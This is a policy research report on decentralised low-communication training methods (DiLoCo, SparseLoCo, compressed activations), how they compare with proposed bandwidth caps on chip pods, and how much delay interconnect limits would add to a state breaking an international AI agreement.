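The best methods used so far in a large training run cut traffic between sites by a factor of about 2,200. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained this way would still need nearly 500 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s. Combining the most favourable published results would reduce that to about 30 times the cap, though no one has shown that the combination works for a large model. Reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating text, is a separate weakness of the cap.

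### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets groups of chips train separately for many steps before they combine their results. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The idea comes from federated averaging, a method for training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. One round works as follows:

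1. All the groups start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on different text for H steps, often between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, captures the total change over all H steps.
4. The groups exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters, and every group continues from there.

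If θ stands for the starting parameters, θₘ for group m's parameters after H steps, and M for the number of groups, then:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

new parameters = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is a decrease of 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, so it also moves the parameter partly in the direction of earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this produces much better models than simple averaging.

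An outer gradient has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps. With H at 500, Llama's pods would exchange 810 GB every 52 minutes instead of every 6.2 seconds, and the average bandwidth would fall from 131 GB/s to about 260 MB/s.

Longer gaps between exchanges make the model worse, because the copies drift apart and their average is less like the result of ordinary training. In the 2023 experiments, a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 follow-up using a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which did slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500.

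Adding groups also reduces quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 128 groups, as in Llama's cluster, would need about 2.6 times as much compute as ordinary training to match its quality. The underlying data come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which found that DiLoCo's performance scales predictably with model size. Larger models seem to lose less quality.

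Later versions mainly reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) synchronises one part of the model at a time and lets the chips keep training during the transfer. Unlike plain DiLoCo, this lowers the peak bandwidth. In Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), a central server combines whatever updates have arrived, so one slow or broken group does not hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies match exactly after each round, and reports results comparable or close to DiLoCo's.

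### Compressing the updates

Developers can also shrink each exchange, either by storing every number in fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification).

SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest recent run, does both. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

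64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The 16-bit gradients in Scher and Thiergart's calculation would take about 73 times as many.

With error feedback, the chips keep a record of the changes they did not send and add most of it to the next round's update. A small change that repeats in the same direction therefore grows until it is among the 64 largest. This is the main reason such heavy compression does so little damage.

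### Sending activations instead

With pipeline parallelism, pods that hold different layers send each other activations instead of the full gradients. Activations need less bandwidth because their size depends on the model's width, not on its total number of parameters. In Llama's training, each pod processed about 131,000 tokens per step and then exchanged 810 GB of gradients, or about 6 MB per token. The activations for one token take up 33 KB at one boundary between pods, and the token itself takes about 2 bytes as text.

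Larger models are easier to split this way. Doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips do more computing for every byte they send. Epoch AI credits this observation to the 2023 paper on SWARM, a method for pipeline training over slow connections.

The company Pluralis has since compressed activations about 100-fold by training the model to keep them within a small set of directions. It used this method to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet (*Agora*, 2026). At the same compression, Llama's activations would take about 330 bytes per token, still more than 150 times as much as text.

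### The largest runs

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Sites | What the sites exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 8-bit updates every 100 steps |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not stated | Compressed updates every step |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time | Updates every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold |
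| Test model (April 2026) | Google | 12 billion | Not stated | 4 US regions | Decoupled DiLoCo updates |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | Activations, compressed about 100-fold |

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and a thousandth of Grok 4's. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone could join with a site of at least eight B200 chips. The sites alternated 20 minutes of training with an average of 70 seconds of communication, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82%.

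The model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so we can't isolate the effect of the training method from these scores. But the model scored far higher than the earlier internet runs. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing.

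Google's experiments allow a fairer comparison because they used the same model and data for both methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in eight separate groups averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% with ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training for a 9-billion-parameter model and for small mixture-of-experts models.

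Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*), which is fast for low-communication training. In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. That is 236 times less, but still 840 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second.

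### How much bandwidth is still missing

Covenant-72B's sites used much less. At 146-fold compression, one update for the whole model takes up about 2 GB. Each site had to upload one of these every 21 minutes or so, for an average of 12 megabits per second. It also had to download the updates from up to 19 other sites, which averages about 240 megabits per second. (The download would take ten minutes at the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give as the limit, not 70 seconds, so either the links were faster or the 70 seconds leave out part of the transfer.)

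The uploads alone would be 12 times the cap. The 128 H100s that would share the cap have about seven times the computing speed of a site with eight B200s, so they would finish their steps sooner and have to send updates more often.

The table applies the published methods to Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100s running at full speed. It assumes that a central server averages the updates and returns the result in equally compressed form. This assumption favors the developer, because different pods select different changes to send, and their average is harder to compress.

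| What each pod sends | Bandwidth needed | Multiple of the 125 KB/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 131 GB/s | 1,050,000 |
| Activations, with the model split between two pods | 1.4 GB/s | 11,000 |
| DiLoCo updates every 500 steps | 260 MB/s | 2,100 |
| DiLoCo updates every 30 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 60 MB/s | 480 |
| Activations compressed 100-fold, with the model split between two pods | 14 MB/s | 110 |
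| DiLoCo updates every 500 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 3.6 MB/s | 29 |
| Text, for a finished model | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |

Covenant-72B's method cuts communication more than any other demonstrated on a model of more than 70 billion parameters. It reduces the data sent by a factor of 2,200 compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart allowed for a factor of 10,000, more than four times as large, so their allowance was cautious for methods proven at that size.

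The limit may not be cautious enough for much longer. The method in the 500-step row cuts communication by a factor of about 37,000, but it combines two results that researchers have so far obtained separately. The 500-step gap comes from models hundreds of times smaller than Llama, and nobody knows how much quality a large model would lose by combining such long gaps with such heavy compression.

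### DiLoCo on the 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo against their prototype monitor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two nodes, first in the ordinary way and then with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

The monitor still detected the run. DiLoCo sent data in bursts with long gaps between them rather than in a steady flow, and the bursts reached 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the alert threshold of 1 MB/s.

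This was an easy test for the monitor, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a basic version of DiLoCo that did not compress the updates. They call it a naive attempt and list stronger methods as future work.

### How far training over the internet could grow

Epoch AI expects that bandwidth won't limit decentralised training any time soon. Its estimate assumes ordinary internet connections, with upload speeds of about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like V3 by sending full gradients at every step would take 5,000 years. With low-communication methods, however, runs much larger than today's are feasible.

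Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is collecting enough chips. The largest decentralised runs grew about 20-fold per year between 2020 and 2025, while the largest runs overall grew fivefold per year, but the decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once ran fast enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

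A government breaking an agreement might already own enough chips, but its links would be much slower than an ordinary internet connection. The cap allows a whole pod about a sixtieth of the upload speed Epoch AI assumes for one household.

Training becomes much more expensive as bandwidth falls towards that level. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training runs of 10²⁵ operations, about three times V3's total, across groups of chips, each with at most the computing speed of 16 H100s. The table shows the cheapest hardware that could finish such a run within about two years.

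| Bandwidth per group (megabits per second) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 million |
| 100 | $31 million |
| 30 | $119 million |
| 10 | $2.8 billion |

Cutting bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second slightly more than doubles the cost, but cutting it further to 10 multiplies the cost by another 90. Scher and Thiergart's cap is lower still, at 1 megabit per second, and groups eight times as large would have to share it.

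The exact amounts are uncertain. Rahman based the simulation mostly on experiments with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Better methods could also shift the whole curve. Rahman raised the simulator's assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after the results from Covenant-72B.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the limit

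In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, partly because generating text uses them inefficiently and partly because developers often discard answers the model would learn nothing from. According to Epoch AI, generating answers for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2025, took four times as much computing as updating the model.

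Pods that generate answers do not need to exchange gradients with each other. They send out text, and a bandwidth limiter cannot distinguish text for training from text for customers. Only the chips that update the model need fast links among themselves, and those could all be in one pod.

The cap still limits how often the other pods can receive the updated model. At 125 KB/s, sending all of a 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would take six days, and a model the size of V3 would take four months. By comparison, DeepSeek generated a new set of answers for R1-Zero every 18 minutes on average.

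Developers can partly work around this delay by letting pods keep writing answers with a version of the model that is a few steps old. Epoch AI reports that lags of two to five steps are common. Developers can also use LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the parameters, so there is much less to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test their limit against reinforcement learning or LoRA.

Smaller runs might fit inside one pod and not need the capped links. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 12 days of reinforcement learning on R1 and its trial version. That equals four pods, so one pod could do the same work in about seven weeks. If most future progress comes from reinforcement learning on existing models, an agreement will also have to limit or check what the chips do inside each pod.

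### Tighter caps

Lowering the cap is one response to better training methods. Scher and Thiergart's figure leaves room for this because it allows 17 bits per token, and they expect that compression could bring this below one bit. At one bit per token, a pod would need only 5 KB/s to receive users' text, so the cap could be about 17 times tighter. The most favourable combination of training methods would then need nearly 500 times the permitted bandwidth, instead of 29 times.

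The parties could also set a lower cap for outgoing data, since models usually generate text much more slowly than they process it. Training updates have to travel both ways, so the lower cap would determine training speed.

Compressing the text matters more with faster chips. A cap of 1.4 MB/s would be loose enough for a busy rack running R1, and training R1 with Covenant-72B's method would need about 44 times that bandwidth. With 500 steps between exchanges, training would need less than three times the permitted bandwidth, so the cap would do little to hinder it. Compressing the text to one bit per token would allow a cap of 90 KB/s, and training with 500 steps between exchanges would then need about 40 times the permitted bandwidth.

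Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that training methods will improve enough to close the gap with text completely.

### MIRI's memory threshold

A cap works only on chips that the parties to an agreement know about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement under which countries would register and monitor every cluster faster than 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI added a second threshold, based on memory, in response to advances in low-communication training.

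MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) sets the new threshold at 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either threshold would have to register. (The definition also mentions links of 25 gigabits per second. This figure helps to decide whether separate chips count as one cluster, and is not a cap on bandwidth.)

Memory matters because DiLoCo works best when each group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their computing speed, so a group under the original threshold could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that the new rule would reduce the largest model that fits in an unregistered group from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer would then have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split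 a larger one between groups and send activations over slow links.

The developer would need about five times as many groups to reach the same quality. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more, although MIRI had earlier said the cost would nearly double. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so most research machines would stay below the threshold.

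The extra cost alone would not stop a government, and Rahman rates the measure as only moderately effective. Its main benefit is that a larger operation is easier to discover. More sites require more purchases and staff, which gives chip registries, whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections more chances to detect the operation. Such inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

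Rahman does not recommend bandwidth caps for unregistered chips, because governments would have to slow down everyone's internet connections. But in registered data centres, inspectors can limit the links between pods without affecting anyone else's connection.

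## How much delay would interconnect limits add to a breakout?

A cap on the links between pods would probably add between a few days and seven months to a breakout, because a state that openly broke the agreement would remove the cap before training. A permanent limit as mild as the H800's would add at most about four weeks to a 100-day run. Only a limit both tight and very hard to remove could add years. Other countries would also get earlier warning with pods, because the state has to restore the links before it can start training.

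### The steps of a breakout

If a state took every step in order, its breakout time would be:

breakout time = preparation + restoring the links + adapting the software + (run length × slowdown factor)

Preparation means collecting data, designing the model and testing ideas on a small scale. The run length is how long training would take without any limit. Many of these steps can overlap, and a state can take some of them before it visibly breaks the agreement:

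| Step | Before the breach? | At the same time as other steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Mostly, if the agreement allows small experiments | Yes |
| Buying network parts | Yes, unless someone tracks the sales | Yes |
| Restoring the links | No, because inspectors would see it | Yes |
| Adapting the software | Mostly, on small clusters | Yes |
| Training | No | Partly, on chips that are already connected |

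Early preparation counts towards breakout time, but it gives other countries no warning. The calculations below therefore start at the first step that inspectors would see. For a well-prepared state:

time after the breach = the longer of (restoring the links, remaining software work) + (run length × slowdown factor)

How much a state can prepare depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². A state could still test a design in smaller runs, which would need no approval. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods, making such tests harder to justify.

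The software work does not have to take long. When Meta began training large language models, it scaled its training jobs from 128 chips to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks (Meta, 2025). Making these jobs reliable was harder because one faulty chip could stop the whole run, but Meta eventually cut interruptions about 50-fold. A state starting today could build on published code, including DeepSeek's.

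The three cases below use the same example, a run that would take 100 days on 16,384 H100s if nothing limited their links. The cluster would have 128 pods of 128 chips, like the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. That length is realistic because, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 A100s in 90 to 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the example run would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 50 times the draft's limit.

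### A limit like the H800's

Suppose the chips have slow NVLink but a normal network between nodes, as H800s do. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the slowdown factor is at most about 1.2, so a run that would otherwise take 100 days would take at most about 120.

The likely delay is shorter. If slow NVLink slows training by 4%, a plausible figure for V3, the run takes four extra days. A dense model that relies on tensor parallelism could take up to 29 extra days, though engineers could probably avoid some of that delay.

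This delay grows in proportion to the length of the run. A 200-day run would take up to 58 extra days, and a state that trained three models in a row would lose time on each. But the state could make up for the slowdown with at most 29% more chips, if it had them.

### Pods that slow training 100-fold

Now suppose the chips have normal NVLink, but each pod has a 125 KB/s cap. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this cap would slow training about 100-fold, so the run would take about 10,000 days, or 27 years.

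No government would wait that long when it could reconnect the pods. It would compare the time it would lose under the cap with the time it needs to remove the cap, and choose the shorter:

added delay = the smaller of (run length × (slowdown factor − 1)) and (time to remove the limit)

If reconnecting the pods takes 30 days, the cap delays a 100-day training run by 30 days for any slowdown factor above 1.3. If reconnecting takes six months, slowdown factors above 2.8 add no further delay.

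A very tight cap is still useful against secret training. If a cap only doubled the training time, a state could leave the cap in place and train for 200 days while inspectors saw the correct equipment. If the cap slowed training 100-fold, the state would have to change the wiring, which inspectors can see.

The state could also remove the cap only partly, for example by reconnecting a tenth of the pods. This would require less work and might lower the chance of discovery, but the run would then take about 1,000 days.

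### How long does rewiring take?

The best public evidence comes from companies that built large clusters quickly. NVIDIA (2024) reports that xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips, in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that others had told the company to expect 24 months, and that xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days.

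A state with pods would already have the building, power, cooling and working chips, so it would have less to do than xAI did. Colossus's 122 days is therefore a cautious estimate for a state that has the network parts. The 19 days may be closer, but Nvidia doesn't say how many of the chips were training by then. xAI and Nvidia were also both advertising an exceptional project.

Meta's experience is a closer match because Meta converted buildings that were already in use. It turned five working data centres into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months". That time included moving the old servers out, which a state reconnecting its pods would not have to do.

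*From bare metal to a 70B model* describes a much smaller cluster, in which the AI company Imbue wired together 4,088 H100s using 320 InfiniBand switches in three layers and more than 12,000 connections. That is about three connections per chip, or one for each layer of switches.

At the same ratio, the 16,384 chips in the example would need about 49,000 connections and 1,300 switches. If the lowest layer stays in place inside the pods, about 33,000 connections remain to be made. If a technician needs 15 minutes to connect and check each one, a hundred technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about ten days.

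Finding faults would add time. The top layer of Imbue's network had the wrong design, which left it with eight separate networks instead of one, and workers had to rewire it. Many connections then failed only under load, so the engineers wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. About 10% of the machines also failed to start at first. A state would have fewer such failures because its pods would already be in daily use.

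Thirty days is therefore a reasonable guess for a full network of this size if the parts are already available. The work could take longer if the plans are poor or the parts have deteriorated in storage. A cluster of 170,000 chips, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, would need about ten times as many technicians to finish in the same time.

### A smaller network may be enough

The state may not need to restore the whole network. In Llama's layout, each pod holds a complete copy of the model, so tensor and pipeline traffic stays inside the pod and only gradients have to travel between pods.

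If the state gave each of the 16 nodes in a pod one fast outside link, instead of one for each of its eight chips, the pod could send 640 GB/s at a realistic 40 GB/s per link. In an ordinary AllReduce, the pod sends about 1,620 GB per training step, which would take about 2.5 seconds. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, so most or all of the transfer could happen while the chips compute.

This network would join 2,048 links. Two layers of 64-port switches are enough, which takes 96 switches and about 4,100 connections. The same hundred technicians could make these connections in less than two days, though testing would take longer.

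Scher and Thiergart's design might need even less work. The switch they suggest for loading models can open a 400 gigabit per second connection, so the fast equipment would still be in place when the breach began. If the state left every switch open and could route traffic between pods, each pod would have 50 GB/s of bandwidth.

Exchanging Llama's gradients at that speed would take about 32 seconds per step, so ordinary training would take about five times as long. DiLoCo synchronises the pods less often, and an exchange every 100 steps would add only about 5% to the training time. A fast connection that physically carries data only into the pod would prevent the pods from synchronising this way.

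### Buying the parts

A state that has to order new equipment could wait much longer. None of these companies reports how long it waited for switches or optical parts, so the estimates here assume six months for a large order. The real wait would depend on demand, export controls and whether a government could take equipment from other users.

A stockpile would remove this wait. The old network parts might still be in a warehouse, because the data centre would have used them before the agreement. If the state had to buy a second set for 16,384 chips, it would cost about $72 million, at the $4,400 per connection that Zhao and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek's efficient layout. That is about a fifth of the price of the chips, at $20,000 each.

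Inspectors could require the state to hand over or destroy the old parts and could track sales of new ones. But fast switches also have uses outside AI training. In 2023 Meta built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, one with InfiniBand and the other with Ethernet, the standard type of network in data centres. Colossus uses Ethernet too, although Nvidia says standard Ethernet would perform much worse. A state could therefore take at least some parts from data centres that do not train AI.

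The table shows how the delay depends on what the state has to restore, assuming the software is ready by the time the links are.

| What the state has to do | Assumed time before training (days) | Total for a 100-day run (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Open switches on fast links that are still in place | 3 | 103 |
| Connect one link per node with stored parts | 10 | 110 |
| Restore the whole network with stored parts | 30 | 130 |
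| Build a complete cluster as fast as xAI did | 122 | 222 |
| Order new parts, then restore the whole network | 210 | 310 |

If the software needs another three weeks after the breach, the totals in the first two rows rise to 121 days and the others stay the same. The first row's total also assumes a training method that makes full use of the slower connection.

The state can recover part of the delay by training on each group of pods as soon as it is connected. Imbue ran training jobs on 100 to 200 of its 511 machines while still repairing the network. If the state reconnects its pods at a steady pace over 30 days and uses them immediately, it does about 15 days' worth of training in that time. The run then finishes after 115 days instead of 130.

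### Limits inside the chip

A limit built into the chip can be much harder to remove than a network cap. The H800's limit is probably built in, though Nvidia has published little about how it works. The chip had to satisfy the same export rule as the A800, which Nvidia reportedly slowed by blowing fuses in finished chips. DeepSeek designed V3 around the slow links, which suggests it had no easy way to restore their full speed.

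But a permanent limit adds little delay if it is mild, as the H800's was. Developers trained under it. A pod's cap is tight, but a government can remove it. To add years, a limit would have to be tight, impossible for the chip's owner to undo, and applied to the chip's network connection as well as NVLink.

Suppose such a limit slows training 100-fold. The delay then depends on where the state can get unrestricted chips:

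| Situation | Total for a 100-day run (days) |
|---|---|
| The state can undo the limit in 30 days | 130 |
| The state can get unrestricted chips in one year | 465 |
| A tenth of the state's chips are older and have no limit | 1,000 |
| The state can get unrestricted chips in three years | 1,195 |
| The state can neither undo the limit nor get other chips | 10,000 |

These times are assumptions, and the state would choose the fastest available option. The totals for new chips assume the state installs them as they arrive and ends up with as much computing speed as before.

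Existing chips are a serious weakness of this approach. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, and the example run needs fewer than 0.1% of those. An agreement would have to require countries to replace these chips, keep them in monitored pods or add limits to them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

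How quickly a state can get new chips depends on whether it controls a suitable factory. Nvidia got the A800 into production in about two months because it altered an existing chip. If a manufacturer similarly adds a bandwidth limit at the end of production, a government that controls the factory can skip that step. It could then make chips without the limit in the normal production time, with no need for a new design.

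Most governments have no factory that can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think the parties could track every new chip and, in the worst case, stop production. As long as that holds, a state with only bandwidth-limited chips could face a delay of many years.

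### Why a removable limit can still be useful

Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement that relies on network equipment would be "very easy to break", for example after a change of government. They cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent. They write that a limit would need to be more permanent if it had to last for decades.

But Scher and Thiergart also see advantages in equipment that people can change. The parties can adjust the size of the pods as models change, or allow large training runs again if they become safe. A country may also be more willing to sign if it knows it can leave. They add that limits inside chips have a similar weakness over long periods, because a determined state could build its own chips without them.

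*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also supports the political argument. After surveying earlier treaties, Finke argues that governments prefer agreements with a credible way out, especially on AI, where their view of the risks may change quickly. An agreement that takes away too much of their freedom makes violations more likely.

Finke suggests that a country should give four months' notice before it withdraws. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and Finke wants the parties to have time to stay ahead of an outside country that starts building one. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre is 12 months.

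A notice period could add more delay than the rewiring. If the caps had to stay in place until the notice expired, a country that withdrew lawfully would need four months for the notice, 30 days to rewire the links and 100 days for the training run, or a little over eight months. A country that cheated would ignore the notice period, so inspectors would still have to monitor the links.

### How this compares with proposed targets

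An essay from September 2026 proposes a breakout time of two to three years for an AI pause. If the training run takes 100 days, everything else would have to take 630 to 995 days to reach that figure. Rewiring with stored parts would account for only about 30 of those days, and even with a long wait for new parts, the total would be ten months.

The comparison is inexact because the proposed target covers the whole path from permitted AI to dangerous AI, which may take several training runs with research between them. Suppose the path takes three 100-day runs and 400 days of research, or 700 days in total. Restoring the links adds 30 days once, or 4%. An H800-like limit slows every run, but could add only up to 87 days in total, or 12%.

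Interconnect limits would therefore contribute little to such a target, and most of the delay would have to come from other measures. The essay suggests lowering the permitted level of AI or allowing each organisation fewer chips. With a tenth of the chips, the 100-day run would take 1,000 days. A government can't undo that slowdown by moving cables, although it could try to buy or seize more chips.

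The target is long partly because forecasts of AI progress are uncertain. The essay recommends aiming for three years and perhaps getting one, because aiming for one year might leave only four months. Even the one-year margin that the Iran deal set would require 265 days of delay on top of a 100-day training run, more than any of the rewiring estimates above.

### Time to notice and respond

Other countries can act on a breakout only if they notice it early enough. Gan's condition for a pause between a leading country and a follower is that detecting a secret advance and responding to it together take less time than the follower needs to catch up.

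Pods help mainly with detection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe cameras and network measurements as well. Inspectors would quickly notice workers connecting thousands of cables, and if the state shut the inspectors out, that would itself be a warning.

Suppose that without pods, inspectors discover a 100-day run on day 60, leaving governments 40 days to respond. With pods, the breakout takes 130 days and inspectors notice the rewiring on day 3, leaving 127 days. Of the 87 days gained, 30 come from the longer breakout and 57 from earlier detection. These dates are assumptions, and the benefit would be smaller if inspectors could recognise forbidden training quickly without pods.

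Responding to a violation may take longer than detecting it, because governments have to confirm it, agree on what it means and decide what to do. If detection takes three days and the response takes 90, they would act on day 93. That would be a week before the run finished if rewiring caused no delay, or 37 days before if it caused a 30-day delay.

Gan's model shows why a fixed timetable for responses can fail. In its illustrative calibration, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. If the follower cheats after a year and the leader notices ten months later, the follower is already ahead.

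Rewiring could slow this clock. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation can last until month 19, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If the follower also had to spend about six weeks restoring its links before it could make any progress, cooperation could last until about month 24. (This calculation assumes that catch-up times keep falling at the rate Gan gives and that the other conditions stay the same.)

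This gain disappears if the leader responds by restarting its own training, because the leader's chips would be in pods too. If both countries need six weeks to restore their links, the follower's breakout and the leader's response are both delayed by six weeks. The delay helps more if governments respond in ways that need no training, such as sanctions or cutting power to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable for monitored sites, since inspectors can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. But cutting the power requires control of the site, and Finke assumes that the parties could not stop each other's AI development by force of equipment.

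The cap adds no delay if the chips are unknown to inspectors. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cluster in the example would exceed that level, but a state could split it between two smaller sites.

### When the run itself gets shorter

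Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a 100-day run would get shorter over time. The table assumes that the computing needed falls fourfold per year during an agreement, the rate Amodei estimates for training costs, and that the state's chips stay the same.

| Years into the agreement | Run length on all 128 pods (days) | Pods needed to finish in 100 days |
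|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 128 |
| 1 | 25 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2 |

How the delay changes over time depends on the type of limit. An H800-like limit lengthens a run by a percentage, so if a run that takes 100 days now would take 25 a year later, a 20-day delay would shrink to five. If the limit keeps pods disconnected, restoring the whole network would still take 30 days, longer than the 25-day run that follows. But the state could train in 100 days with 32 pods instead of 128, and reconnecting those might take about a quarter of the time.

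After about three and a half years, a single pod could complete the run in 100 days. The state would not need to remove the cap, and inspectors watching the links would see nothing unusual. If the computing needed for the run fell by only half each year, reaching that point would take seven years.

Faster hardware has the same effect. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that GPT-4's training run, which took 90 to 100 days, would take about six days on 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation. If a state could keep adding chips to its monitored pods, or replace them with faster ones, the delay from the cap would not grow with the state's computing power.

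An agreement could slow this erosion by restricting research on training methods, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. They would verify the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Researchers can do this work on far fewer chips than a large training run needs, so watching the links between pods would reveal little about it.
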